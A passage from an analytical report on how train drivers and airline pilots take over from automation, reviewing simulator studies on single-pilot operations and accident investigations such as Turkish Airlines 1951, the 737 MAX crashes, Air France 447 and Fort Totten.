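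Participants who made a mistake repeated the task until they succeeded, so the takeover times do not show how often people make mistakes. The researchers also told participants to stay focused for the whole 20 minutes. Experienced drivers might respond faster, but they might respond more slowly after several quiet hours.

A takeover on a railway can also involve people outside the cab. In the Europe's Rail report that forecast how Swedish drivers' work would change, Julia Lo and colleagues describe a Dutch simulation of GoA2 trains between Hoofddorp and Weesp, near Amsterdam. The simulation put a driver's workstation in one room and a traffic control centre in another. Participants rated their workload and trust in the automation. Workload rose for traffic controllers, who direct trains in one area, and for network controllers, because the information from the automatic trains did not fit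 the controllers' existing software and procedures.

Better software might remove this extra work, and a workload rating does not measure how well someone would handle an emergency. Still, busy controllers can make takeovers more dangerous, as the Union Station incident in Washington showed.

### One pilot flying while the other sleeps

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO), in which one airline pilot would fly alone during the cruise while the other sleeps. EASA commissioned a study of eMCO from a group that included the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre (NLR) and DLR. The study also took a preliminary look at single-pilot operations (SiPO), in which an airliner would have only one pilot from take-off to landing.

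In *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, Zon and Roelen (2025) asked whether eMCO could be as safe as keeping two pilots in the cockpit. They considered how scenarios such as an engine failure or a sick passenger would change if one pilot had to start dealing with them alone. They drew on published research, interviews with manufacturers, a large survey of pilots and two simulator experiments.

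The first experiment tested the effects of waking a pilot unexpectedly (Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier, 2025, *Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of sleep inertia” and Task 6*). The second focused on workload and decisions (Niedermeier and Buch, 2025, *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*).

| | A320 simulator, Braunschweig | A350 simulator, Munich |
|---|---|---|
| Crews | Five | Tested over nine days |
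| Pilot left in control | Captain | The captain's colleague |
| Resting pilot | Slept in the cockpit | Waited outside the simulator, without sleeping |
| Problem | Airport closure, then an engine fire three minutes later | A passenger's worsening illness; a double hydraulic failure |
| Warning given to crews | None about an early end to the rest | Told that the rest would end early |
| What researchers examined | A fire soon after waking, compared with one 40 minutes after a full rest period | How the pilot coped alone and how the crew made decisions |

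In the A320 experiment, the crews arrived at three in the morning and the simulated flight began at six. Three crews had their rest cut short after 67 minutes, and two completed the planned two and a half hours. The interrupted crews dealt with the engine fire as quickly as the others. But in one interrupted crew, the first officer did not feel fit to act after waking, so the captain did the work of both pilots.

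Three crews are far too few to show that waking a pilot suddenly is safe. All three dealt with the fire, but three successes in a row would happen about one time in 20 even if crews in this situation succeeded only 37% of the time. Fischer and colleagues had planned to test ten crews twice each but had trouble recruiting them. The fire also did not wake anyone, because the airport closure had gotten the first officers up just a few minutes earlier.

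The captains felt more tired and bored while they were alone at the controls and the other pilot rested than before or after. Some pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep. The early start must have contributed, but airline pilots also fly at night. If the pilot in control falls asleep while the other is resting, nobody is watching the aircraft.

In the A350 experiment, pilots who expected the passenger's illness to get worse and called their colleague back early had a lower workload than those who waited. One pilot chose an unsuitable diversion airport, and the crew corrected the choice only after the captain returned and they reviewed the options together. Workload during the hydraulic failure varied widely between crews and was sometimes high. The pilots considered a working autopilot essential for one person to complete all the recovery steps.

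Under the procedure, the returning captain could not act or help decide anything for 15 minutes, to allow for sleepiness. Most participants found this rule hard to follow. None of the captains had slept, so the experiment may exaggerate the difficulty. But pilots who have just woken are poor judges of their own alertness, so a drowsy captain might take over too soon.

### If the pilot in control cannot act

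In an ordinary cockpit, each pilot can notice if the other falls ill. Zon and Roelen cite a simulation published in 1971 in which colleagues took 90 seconds on average, and up to four minutes, to detect a subtle incapacitation. Zon and Roelen found no equipment that could detect incapacitation as well as a second pilot. Cameras can track eyelids, for example, but may work poorly with sunglasses or changing light, and pilots are unlikely to accept sensors attached to their bodies.

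Cabin crew could check on the pilot every 15 minutes. A pilot who fell ill at a random moment between checks would wait an average of seven and a half minutes for the next one. A short visit might also miss a pilot who was confused but could still answer routine questions, and cargo flights have no cabin crew.

The associated survey suggests that milder problems are common. Pilots reported noticing subtle incapacitation in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours (Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025, *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs*). The survey did not define "subtle incapacitation", and many of these cases were probably severe tiredness. Pilots may also have missed some cases.

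Roelen and van Droogenbroeck also cite American accident data from 1980 to 1989. In charter and other on-demand flights, 32 cases of pilot incapacitation led to 32 deaths, all on flights with one pilot. In 51 cases on scheduled airline flights, the other pilot recovered the aircraft safely. This is good evidence that a second pilot can save an aircraft, but accident records may omit lone pilots who fell ill and still landed, which would make single-pilot flights look more dangerous than they were.

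The second pilot is less useful just after waking because sleep inertia, or grogginess, can last up to 35 minutes. European guidance already allows a pilot to nap in the cockpit for up to 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes of recovery before taking control. A rest period under extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO) would last two to two and a half hours, so the pilot in control would be alone for longer and the other might wake from deeper sleep.

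A sudden loss of cabin pressure leaves much less time. At 35,000 feet, people typically remain able to act for only 15 to 30 seconds. The sleeping pilot would have to wake up, understand what had happened and put on a mask within that time. Zon and Roelen could not establish whether this was realistic.

Even healthy pilots have to leave the seat for toilet breaks, on average a little over two hours apart, which is about the length of the rest period. A pilot who cannot wait until the resting pilot has fully woken up leaves a drowsy colleague in charge of the aircraft.

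A pilot flying alone also has nobody to check their decisions. Software could check some predictable tasks, such as whether a setting is within range, but Zon and Roelen found no replacement for a second person's judgement across all the decisions a crew might face. In the A350 experiment, the captain's return exposed the mistake about the airport, but on a real flight the captain might have returned too late.

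### A verdict on present cockpits

Zon and Roelen concluded that nobody can currently show that eMCO would be as safe as normal two-pilot operations. EASA accepted this for present cockpit designs and "within the limits of the research", but did not conclude that flying with one pilot would be unsafe in every aircraft.

The distinction matters because manufacturers intend to fly eMCO with new equipment. They had not given Zon and Roelen details of how it would work, so the researchers could not judge whether, for example, a new monitoring system would detect an ill pilot in time. A manufacturer could still show that its design is safe enough, but until it does, regulators have no good reason to assume so.

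The conclusion was also specific to eMCO. Gilbert, in *EASA Pauses Research into Single-pilot Flight Operations*, quotes it as applying to "one-pilot crew operations", which sounds broader than the wording on EASA's website. The agency plans to focus first on putting new cockpit technology into aircraft flown by two pilots. In the longer term, data from those flights could show whether a "smart cockpit" makes a smaller crew possible.

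SiPO would be harder to justify because there would be no second pilot on board to wake. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck reason that if the only pilot collapsed during take-off, the aircraft would have to detect this almost immediately, then either stop or complete the take-off, choose an airport and land. An aircraft that could do all this could fly itself, and the pilot would be useful mainly for making decisions when something unforeseen happened. This is close to the situation Bainbridge described.

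A pilot on the ground could help, but the aircraft would then depend on a secure and reliable radio link. If each ground pilot looked after one flight throughout, the airline would still need two pilots per flight. If each looked after several, they would face the same combination of boredom and sudden work as the pilot in the air.

### Manual and mental skills

The pilots in the A350 experiment relied on the autopilot while they dealt with the hydraulic failure. If the autopilot fails too, the pilots have to fly by hand. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) examined how well pilots keep the skills this requires. They had 16 airline pilots fly routine and unusual flights in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation, graded their flying and asked what they were thinking about.

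The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft reasonably well, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the mental tasks of flying without automation, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising a failed instrument. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse at these tasks. This does not prove that mind-wandering caused the loss of skill, since pilots who found the tasks difficult may also have been less engaged. With 16 participants, the study is also too small to give a good estimate of how many pilots have a serious problem.

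In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) found clearer signs of fading manual skill. They asked 126 randomly selected airline pilots to fly an instrument approach by hand, without the flight director. Long-haul pilots, who make far fewer landings, strayed further from the correct path than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total flying experience did.

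These results are compatible, because a pilot can be less precise and still control the aircraft safely. Haslbeck and Hoermann compared pilots who already worked in different fleets, so other differences between the fleets could explain part of the gap. Their pilots flew a planned approach, whereas a pilot who takes over after a failure must also work out what is wrong.

Together, the two studies suggest that practising landings by hand is not enough to keep a pilot ready to take over. A pilot can steer accurately through an approach with the autopilot off and still get little practice in diagnosing a false speed reading or navigating without the map. The London Underground has drivers make some passenger trips by hand, which probably has the same limitation. These trips maintain drivers' ability to control a train but give them few unusual faults to solve.

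### Trouble that participants expect

Airline pilots often know which emergencies they will face in a training session. To test whether this matters, Casner, Geven and Williams (2013), in *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, gave 18 airline pilots three emergencies from standard training, each in both its familiar form and a less predictable one. The pilots responded appropriately and similarly to the familiar versions, but their responses to the unexpected ones were less appropriate and varied widely. They had practised responding to each emergency more than recognising it.

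In *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017) found a similar effect with stalls, in which the wing meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift. Twenty airline pilots each recovered from one stall they expected and one they did not, and they had more difficulty following the recovery procedure when the stall surprised them.

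Varied training may help pilots handle surprises. In a second experiment, Landman and colleagues (2018) trained two groups of ten pilots to handle control problems, one with predictable exercises and the other with varied and unpredictable ones. The group with varied training did better in a later surprise test. Because the groups were small, the size of the benefit is uncertain, and the experiment does not show whether it would last through years of ordinary flying.

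In many of the other experiments, participants had good reason to expect a hazard. In Berlin, drivers using PZB saw eight cubes in less than half an hour and knew that more would come. Jing and colleagues gave participants nine warnings in about 15 minutes. A main-line driver may work for months without seeing a dangerous obstacle, and an airline pilot may never have an engine fire outside a simulator. The A320 experiment was closer to real conditions because the crews did not know that their rest might end early, though they probably expected something to happen after being asked to report to a research centre at three in the morning.

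Surprise is also difficult to study because each participant can be properly surprised only once. If researchers surprise 20 pilots once each and all of them recover, they can conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 14%. Testing the same pilots again would add data, but they would be expecting the surprise.

The experiments suggest that people take over best when the warning is simple and audible, the problem resembles one they have recently practised, and they are awake and following what the vehicle is doing. A second person helps with decisions that can wait a few minutes. Most planned takeovers meet these conditions, such as when Washington operators switch to manual before a section of single track, but a sudden failure after hours of uneventful running may meet none of them.

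Nobody can get hurt in a simulator, so participants may watch less carefully than they would with passengers aboard, which could make them perform worse than in real life. But they also meet problems often and expect them, which probably improves their performance more than the lack of danger worsens it. A recovery rate measured in a simulator is therefore more likely to overestimate *d* than to underestimate it, especially for failures that a driver or pilot might meet once in a career.

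## What accident investigations found

Accident investigators study people who did not expect anything to go wrong, a condition simulator researchers can rarely create. Investigators can often use recorder data to time each step to the second. In some accidents, nobody used the override in time. In others, the automation worked against the people using it, and in a few, the person made a mistake while the automation was working correctly.

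### An autothrottle that started landing too early

On 25 February 2009, Turkish Airlines flight 1951, a Boeing 737-800 from Istanbul, crashed into a field 1.5 kilometres short of a runway at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport. Nine of the 135 people aboard died, including all three pilots. The captain was instructing a first officer who was new to the airline, and a third pilot was observing as safety pilot.

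The Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol Airport* (2010) traces the accident to a false height reading. The aircraft had two radio altimeters, which measure height by bouncing radio signals off the ground. At about 2,000 feet, the left altimeter read −8 feet. The autothrottle took its height from the left altimeter and would switch to the right one only if the left registered a fault, which it did not. The autopilot in use took its height from the right altimeter, which was working.

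The autothrottle has a mode called "retard flare", which closes the throttles just before touchdown. It engages below 27 feet if the flaps are extended far enough and the aircraft is not holding or heading for a set altitude. Because of the false reading, the aircraft met all of these conditions as soon as the crew began their final descent. The autothrottle cut the engines to idle for a touchdown while the autopilot kept following the glide path to a runway more than five nautical miles away. As the aircraft slowed, the autopilot raised the nose to stay on the path.

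| Time | Height | Event |
|---|---|---|
| About 10:24:20 | 2,000 ft | Crew start the descent; throttles go to idle and the display reads "RETARD" |
| 10:24:36 | Descending | Safety pilot mentions the radio altimeter failure and the captain acknowledges it |
| 10:25:23 | 750 ft | Speed falls below the selected 144 knots |
| 10:25:47 | 460 ft | Stick shaker vibrates the control column to warn of a stall; speed is 107 knots |
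| 10:25:50 | Above 420 ft | A pilot disconnects the autothrottle, with the throttles at idle |
| 10:25:56 | About 350 ft | A pilot selects full thrust |
| 10:26:02 | Ground | Recording ends |

For the first minute, the aircraft did what the pilots wanted. Controllers had turned it towards the runway close in and too high, so it had to descend and slow down at the same time, which normally requires idle thrust. The display also used the word "RETARD" for an ordinary descent mode. In his *Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation* (2009), written for the Dutch investigation, Sidney Dekker argues that the pilots probably thought they had isolated the faulty altimeter by using the right-hand autopilot. Their manuals and training did not explain that the autothrottle still depended on the left altimeter.

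To catch the error, the pilots had to notice that the aircraft had not stopped slowing at 144 knots, as it should have. They had 24 seconds to do so before the stick shaker started. They spent that time on the landing checklist, and the captain had just asked the safety pilot to warn the cabin crew.

The first officer reacted to the stick shaker almost at once by pushing the throttles about halfway forward. The captain then took control, which probably interrupted the first officer, and the autothrottle pulled the throttles back to idle. In simulator tests, pilots using the normal technique could recover if they acted within about five seconds of the stick shaker, but the crew took nine seconds to select full thrust. By then the aircraft had stalled, and recovering from a stall takes 500 to 800 feet of altitude.

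The Dutch Safety Board concluded that the crew had failed to monitor the speed or carry out the stall procedure correctly. It also said they should have abandoned the landing at 1,000 feet because they had not finished preparing for it. Dekker found no persuasive evidence that the crew had rushed the approach. He pointed out that the captain had almost 11,000 hours on the 737 and that the airline's training at least matched the industry standard.

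Abandoning the landing or having better practice in stall recovery would probably have saved the aircraft. European rules did not require that practice after a pilot's initial training on the aircraft type. But Dekker has the stronger case on prevention. Telling crews to watch more closely leaves in place a design in which one bad reading can idle both engines. A simple automatic check comparing the two altimeters would have exposed the fault whoever was flying, but Dekker notes that 737s of this generation designed before 2005 did not make that comparison.

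### Five minutes of falling speed

The crew of Air Algérie flight 5017 had more than five minutes to notice their falling speed, compared with less than half a minute for the Turkish crew. Their MD-83, a twin-engined jet, left Ouagadougou in Burkina Faso for Algiers at 1.15 a.m. on 24 July 2014 and climbed to 31,000 feet, with the autopilot holding the altitude and the autothrottle controlling the speed. It crashed near Gossi in Mali, killing all 116 people aboard, according to SKYbrary's *MD83, en route, near Gossi Mali, 2014*.

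Ice crystals had blocked pressure sensors at the front of the engines. The autothrottle used these sensors to calculate thrust. The blockage made thrust appear higher than it was, so the autothrottle held the engines below the power needed for level flight. Speed fell from 290 knots to 200 over about five and a half minutes, while the autopilot raised the nose to hold altitude. The aircraft stalled, and the autopilot disconnected about 20 seconds later. The aircraft then rolled left and dived.

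The final report's list of causes, reproduced by the Aviation Safety Network, includes the crew's late reaction to the falling speed, possibly because they were busy avoiding a storm and struggling to communicate with controllers. They also failed to respond to the aircraft's shaking, the stick shaker and the stall warning, or to make the right control inputs. The investigators could not fully explain this because the voice recorder was faulty. Citizen Digital's *Mali jet crash report urges better training, systems* reports that the engine anti-icing system had been left off.

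Better training might have helped the crew at several points, starting with the use of anti-icing. Crews of similar aircraft met the same problem in 2002 and in June 2014, and both recovered. But the autopilot also masked the loss of thrust by holding altitude as speed fell, as Bainbridge warned automation could do. An alarm for falling speed, set well above the stall, would have alerted the crew while they still had minutes to respond. A more capable autothrottle could have detected the lack of thrust from the loss of speed in level flight, whatever the sensors indicated.

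### A train that the signalling lost

The 2009 collision near Fort Totten that led Washington's metro to abandon automatic train operation for 15 years began with a failure of automatic train protection. This system divided the track into sections and sent an electrical signal through the rails of each one. A train's wheels diverted the signal, showing that the section was occupied. After workers replaced a component on 17 June 2009, a stray signal in one section's equipment began to resemble the normal one, so the section appeared empty when a train was in it.

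According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010), the system failed to detect nearly every train there for the next five days. Each train lost its speed command, which made it brake, but it coasted into the next section, where the system detected it again. No operator is known to have reported the problem.

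On the afternoon of 22 June, train 214 entered the faulty section at about 25 mph, although its speed command allowed 45. Traffic was heavy, and the train's operator was driving by hand, against the rules, because he did not trust ATO to stop properly at stations. The train was moving too slowly to coast out of the section and stopped inside it.

Train 112 was following train 214 under automatic train operation (ATO). It received a command of 0 mph at 4:56:41 and stopped about 22 seconds later. The operator told passengers that there was a train ahead. At 4:57:20, with the signalling no longer detecting train 214, the command changed to 55 mph and train 112 accelerated. It hit the stopped train at about 49 mph, a little before 4:58:08, killing the operator and eight passengers. Investigators found the emergency brake button pressed.

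A curve and a fence had hidden the stopped train. In tests, investigators could see part of its rear from 1,180 feet away and all of it from 470 feet. The NTSB calculated that if the operator had braked the moment the whole rear was visible, the trains would still have collided at about 24 mph. A three-second delay would have raised the collision speed to 44 mph.

Those calculations imply that a train travelling at 55 mph needed roughly 580 feet to stop. If the operator had braked at the first partial view of the train ahead, their own train would therefore have stopped about 600 feet short of it, a distance it covered in seven seconds. But seeing part of a train ahead is normal on a busy line. The operator first had to realise that the train ahead was not moving, and then that a system which had always kept trains apart was driving their own train into it. The NTSB cited research showing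 that people are more likely to miss a failure in automation that has proved reliable.

In June 2005, near Rosslyn station, two operators had stopped their trains manually after the same kind of failure. Both trains were in ATO when the operators saw a stopped train ahead and realised they were going too fast. One pressed the ATO stop button and halted an estimated 50 feet short. The next used the emergency brake and stopped about 20 feet short. Engineers then developed a better test for the track equipment, but none of the technicians the NTSB interviewed after Fort Totten knew about it. The NTSB included both the faulty equipment and WMATA's failure to use the test across the system in the probable cause of the Fort Totten accident.

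The train control system at Fort Totten needed to keep track of where trains had been. It calculated speeds only from trains' currently detected positions, so it could not recognize a detection fault when a train disappeared from the middle of the line. WMATA already had software that looked for such disappearances in recorded data. Staff were supposed to run it every month, but WMATA could find no records showing that they had. The NTSB called for the check to run continuously. More operator training would have done little, and a camera on the train would have faced the same curve as the operator. Control-room staff could not have helped either, because the system was producing about 8,000 track-fault alarms a week and clearing them automatically.

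The operator of Train 214 was driving manually out of distrust of the automated station stops, and this contributed to the train's stopping in the section where train detection had failed. The faulty section would not have detected the train whether it was driven manually or automatically, and an automatically driven train might also have entered slowly in heavy traffic.

### Automation that pushed back

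The pilots in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes were already flying by hand, and the automation repeatedly counteracted their inputs. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people aboard. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing 157.

Both aircraft had the Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which Boeing had added so that the MAX would handle like earlier 737s when its nose was high. It worked only in manual flight with the flaps up. If the wing appeared to be meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down for up to about ten seconds. A pilot could reverse the movement with a switch on the control wheel, but if the angle still appeared too steep, MCAS started again five seconds after the pilot released the switch. Pulling back on the control column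 did not stop MCAS, although it would have stopped an automatic nose-down movement of the tail on earlier 737s. To disable MCAS, the pilots had to use two other switches to cut electrical power to the tail motor, and then move the tail by turning a wheel by hand.

MCAS relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) lists this reliance among the nine contributing factors in the Indonesian investigators' report. The sensor on the Lion Air aircraft read about 21 degrees too high. The stick shaker started as the aircraft took off at 6.20 a.m., and the speed and altitude displays disagreed. After the crew raised the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The captain kept countering it, then handed control to the first officer about a minute before the crash.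 The first officer made shorter corrections, and the aircraft dived into the sea at 6.31.

The pilots could feel the nose going down but had no way of knowing why. HeraldNet's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance* quotes the head of the investigation as saying that neither the flight manual nor crew training had mentioned MCAS. The previous evening, another crew had met the same fault in the same aircraft. That crew, with an extra pilot in the cockpit, used switches to cut power to the tail motor and completed the flight. But their written report did not mention the stick shaker or the switches, so the next crew did not learn how they had regained control.

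Before the Ethiopian crash, regulators had ordered airlines to give pilots Boeing's instructions on unwanted tail movements, though without formal training, according to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*. The aircraft took off at 8.38 a.m., and a sensor failed almost immediately. MCAS pushed the nose down at about 8.40 and again some 20 seconds later. The crew cut power to the tail motor within about 35 seconds of the first push, as the instructions required.

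The engines were still at take-off thrust, however, and as the aircraft gained speed, the force of the air on the tail made the wheel too hard to turn. Around two and a half minutes later, the crew apparently restored the power to move the tail electrically. They raised the nose only briefly before MCAS activated again, and the aircraft hit the ground less than half a minute later.

The official accounts disagree about how much the crew contributed to the crash. Flightradar24 reports that the Ethiopian investigators gave only MCAS activation as the probable cause. The NTSB replied that the crew could have recovered the aircraft by managing the situation properly under existing procedures. AIN's *French BEA Concurs with NTSB on Gaps in ET Max Crash Report* (2023) reports that France's air accident agency, the BEA, also criticised the crew's actions, particularly early in the flight. The French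 view carries some weight because Ethiopia had an interest in defending its airline and the United States in defending its manufacturer.

The NTSB was probably right that a crew who reduced thrust early and corrected the tail's angle before cutting power to its trim motor could have survived. But a design's safety depends on what crews actually do, so *d* in the override model is the chance that an ordinary crew recovers while the stick shaker is active and the instruments disagree. Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond to an unwanted MCAS movement within seconds, and had not tested how they would respond with those other warnings active. The redesigned MCAS compares both sensors, activates only once for each event and leaves the pilots enough authority to overcome it with the column. These changes remove the need for a fast diagnosis, which even a well-trained crew might get wrong.

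### An autopilot that gave up

On Air France flight 447, the automation detected that its data were unreliable and returned control to the pilots. The Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009, at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic at night. The captain was resting, and two co-pilots were in the cockpit. All 228 people aboard died in the crash.

According to the BEA's final report, ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. At 2:10:05, the autopilot disconnected, followed by the autothrust. The computers also switched to a mode without stall protection, so they would no longer block commands that could stall the aircraft. The co-pilot who took over pulled the nose up and climbed towards 38,000 feet, losing speed. From 2:10:51, the stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. When the captain returned at about 2:11:42, the aircraft was falling at some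 10,000 feet a minute with its nose up. It hit the sea at 2:14:28.

The probes had recovered within about a minute, so the crew had a flyable aircraft, but they never showed that they recognised the stall. The stall warning contributed to this. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers treated the angle-of-attack readings as invalid, which silenced the warning. It therefore stopped when the aircraft was at its slowest and started again when the pilot lowered the nose, so lowering the nose, the correct action, seemed to make things worse.

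Neither co-pilot had practised flying by hand at high altitude or dealing with unreliable speed readings there. This is a much clearer case for training than the Turkish accident, because the right immediate response was simply to hold the nose and thrust roughly where they had been. The BEA studied 13 earlier cases in which airliners of the same family lost their speed readings, and all of those crews kept control.

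A different design could also have helped. Some newer airliners estimate speed from other measurements when the probes fail, which gives the pilots a speed to fly by and could keep some of the automation working. An autopilot that held the aircraft's last attitude and thrust for a minute would probably have been enough in this case, though engineers would have to show that it was safe in others. Darkness and nearby storms also made the handover harder.

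### People who acted against working automation

A Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev Tu-154 and a DHL Boeing 757 freighter collided near Überlingen, in southern Germany, on 1 July 2002 because the Tupolev's crew followed an air traffic controller's instruction instead of their automated collision-avoidance system. Both aircraft were at about 36,000 feet on crossing paths. The controller, in Zurich, was working alone at two screens while technicians serviced the main radar and telephone systems. He noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend.

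Seven seconds after the controller began instructing the Tupolev's crew to descend, the collision-avoidance systems aboard the two aircraft issued coordinated commands for the Tupolev to climb and the 757 to descend. The 757's crew followed their command. The Tupolev's crew had already started to descend and discussed the contradiction. The controller, who could not see the systems' commands, repeated his instruction, and the Tupolev's crew kept descending. The aircraft collided 36 seconds after the systems issued their commands, killing all 71 people aboard.

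German investigators gave two immediate causes: the controller responded late, and the Tupolev crew descended against the collision-avoidance system's command. They also blamed incomplete and partly contradictory guidance on which instruction took priority. The crew could reasonably have thought that a controller with radar had better information than the cockpit system. Clear training would very likely have prevented the collision, and pilots everywhere now learn to follow the system over the controller. Better software might also have prevented it. A later version more readily reverses its advice when one aircraft moves the wrong way, and some Airbus autopilots can fly the avoidance manoeuvre themselves.

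The controller's instruction would have worked if the 757 had stayed level. An override that is sensible given what the person knows can still cause an accident if another machine's response works only when nobody interferes.

In Kuala Lumpur, manual driving after a breakdown led to a collision. On the evening of 24 May 2021, a train on the driverless Kelana Jaya line developed a fault in its control equipment. A staff member boarded the empty train to drive it away manually but set off in the wrong direction. In a tunnel near KLCC station, it collided head-on with an automatic train carrying 213 passengers. The collision injured more than 200 people, dozens of them seriously.

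The government's inquiry attributed the collision to human error. The faulty train's equipment was out of action, so it lacked the protection that would normally have prevented such a movement, and safety depended on the driver and the control room agreeing on where the train was going. The trains were most dangerous when driven manually without this protection. Staff on a driverless line seldom drive, so more practice would have helped, as would a simple independent device to stop a manually driven train from heading towards another.

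### A driverless train that ran backwards

On 1 June 2019, a train on Yokohama's Kanazawa Seaside Line set off the wrong way from Shin-Sugita, the end of the line, with no staff aboard to intervene. It travelled about 25 metres and hit the buffers at roughly 25 km/h, injuring more than a dozen passengers. Japanese investigators found a broken wire in the circuit that controlled the motors' direction. The motors kept their previous setting, but the automatic system registered that the train had changed direction and commanded it to depart.

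A driver might well have prevented this accident. If the train accelerated steadily, it took about seven seconds to reach the buffers. At a braking rate of 1 metre per second squared, a driver who hit the emergency stop within the first five seconds would have prevented the collision. A driver watching the track would have known almost at once that the train was moving backwards, whereas the operator at Fort Totten had to work out that a train ahead was standing still.

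But a circuit could have provided the same protection without a driver by comparing the direction of the wheels with the intended direction and applying the brakes in well under a second. Designers had assumed that a lost signal would leave the motors in a safe state, but in this accident it left them in the wrong state.

### One bad input and very little time

Most of these accidents started with a single piece of false information, or with several sensors failing for the same reason. The times in the table come from the investigations or from simple calculations based on them.

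| Accident | Source of the false information | Time people had |
|---|---|---|
| Turkish Airlines 1951 | One radio altimeter | About 29 seconds from the speed falling below its target to the last good chance of recovery |
| Air Algérie 5017 | Ice on engine pressure sensors | More than 5 minutes of falling speed |
| Fort Totten | One track section | About 7 seconds from the first partial view to the last point for braking |
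| Lion Air 610 | One angle-of-attack sensor | About 11 minutes from take-off to the crash |
| Ethiopian 302 | One angle-of-attack sensor | Under 4 minutes from the first MCAS push to the crash |
| Air France 447 | Ice in the airspeed probes | 46 seconds from the autopilot disconnecting to the continuous stall warning |
| Yokohama | One broken wire | About 5 seconds |

The Air Algérie and Lion Air crews had minutes to respond, but more time did not guarantee a rescue. The Air Algérie crew seems not to have noticed the problem, and the Lion Air crew could not identify it. Seconds matter most when the person already knows what to do, as the Turkish Airlines first officer did when the stick shaker started.

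On both the Turkish and the Air Algérie aircraft, the automation stayed on and displayed a plausible mode while doing the wrong thing. Crews also faced situations they had not been trained for, and in the Turkish and Lion Air cases the manufacturer had left the fact they most needed out of the manuals.

None of the automation in these accidents used machine learning. The faults were in ordinary rules and wiring, and the most useful remedy was often a second conventional check, such as comparing two sensors or flagging a train that was no longer detected. Better machine judgement would have been most useful on Air France 447, where the computers had to respond without reliable speed readings, and perhaps on Air Algérie 5017. The accidents support the claim that designers keep relying on people to catch faults that the design itself could have caught. They offer little support for the broader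 claim that people remain in control mainly because AI cannot yet cope with uncertainty.

### Rescues that leave no report

Investigators write long reports about disasters but rarely about flights that land safely, so these cases cannot show how often overrides work. The investigation of Turkish Airlines Flight 1951 is unusual because the Dutch Safety Board also looked for flights on which crews had stepped in after a similar altimeter fault and landed safely.

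The same aircraft had shown the fault on each of the two previous days. On 23 February, the autothrottle went into retard flare at about 500 feet on the approach to London Heathrow, and the crew disconnected it after four seconds. The next day, on the approach to Damascus, it stayed in that mode for 94 seconds, and the speed fell 16 knots below target before the crew dealt with it. They then switched the autothrottle back on, and it closed the throttles again ten seconds later. They disconnected it for the rest of the approach and landed safely. Neither crew reported the problem, because they could not reproduce it on the ground and it did not recur on the return flight.

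Pilots often did not report false altimeter readings. Turkish Airlines pilots filed 550 safety reports in 2008, and none mentioned the altimeters. At another airline, pilots reported four cases in which a false height had disconnected the autopilot. When the airline searched its flight data after the Amsterdam crash, it found 17 more on the same aircraft, so its pilots had reported only about a fifth of the 21 cases.

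Boeing knew of two earlier flights, discussed in 2004, on which the autothrottle had entered retard flare mode far above the ground. Together with Heathrow and Damascus, that makes four known rescues before the one crash, or a *d* of 0.8. The true figure was probably higher, because many cases went unreported. The Dutch Safety Board (2010) said in its summary that every other crew facing similar altimeter problems had coped. Pilots nearly always handled this fault, although someone who read only the accident report would conclude that they could not.

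Pilots' successful interventions also delayed a remedy. After its 2004 review, Boeing decided that the fault was not a safety problem, partly because pilots had enough warning to step in. It received few reports, so it had little reason to reconsider. An override that works four times in five, or even 99 times in 100, can make a dangerous fault look harmless until a crew busy with a checklist fails to step in.

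Knowing the outcome can also distort an investigation. Readers of the Turkish transcript know that the speed is falling and can hardly help wondering why nobody looked. Dekker warns that recorded data never fully explain why people acted as they did, so competent investigators can disagree, as they did over Ethiopian 302. Their reports are also meant to prevent accidents, not to decide who should pay for them. American law bars the use of NTSB accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, so a court may have to work out the cause of the same crash again.

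## What passengers, pilots and unions say

People may also stay in cabs and cockpits because passengers want them there and unions defend their jobs. *Airlines want you to get comfortable with flying without a co-pilot* (Whitley, 2022) reports that a Boeing executive called the psychological barriers to single-pilot airliners harder to overcome than the technological ones. If so, airliners will keep a second pilot even after automation is good enough to do without one.

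### What train passengers find acceptable

Julia Lo and colleagues surveyed European residents in five languages for the same Europe's Rail report that forecast how Swedish drivers' work would change. They recruited 165 people through social media and 381 through a commercial panel that paid each person €1.50. After they removed incomplete and unusually timed responses, 519 remained. The questions covered travel habits, what people value in a rail service, what help and security they would want on an automated train, and how much automation they preferred.

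Respondents read a description of each Grade of Automation (GoA) and chose the one they found most acceptable for their own travel. Forty-seven percent chose GoA3, which has an attendant but no driver, while 36% chose GoA2, 10% chose GoA1 and 7% chose GoA4.

The question asked which grade of automation respondents liked best, so it does not support Lo and colleagues' statement that only 7% "accepted" unattended trains. Someone who likes GoA3 best may still be quite willing to ride a GoA4 train. When asked to choose between a human driver and an autonomous train, 53% had no preference, 35% wanted the driver and 12% wanted the autonomous train. The average intention to use autonomous trains regularly was 3.5 on a five-point scale, slightly above the midpoint.

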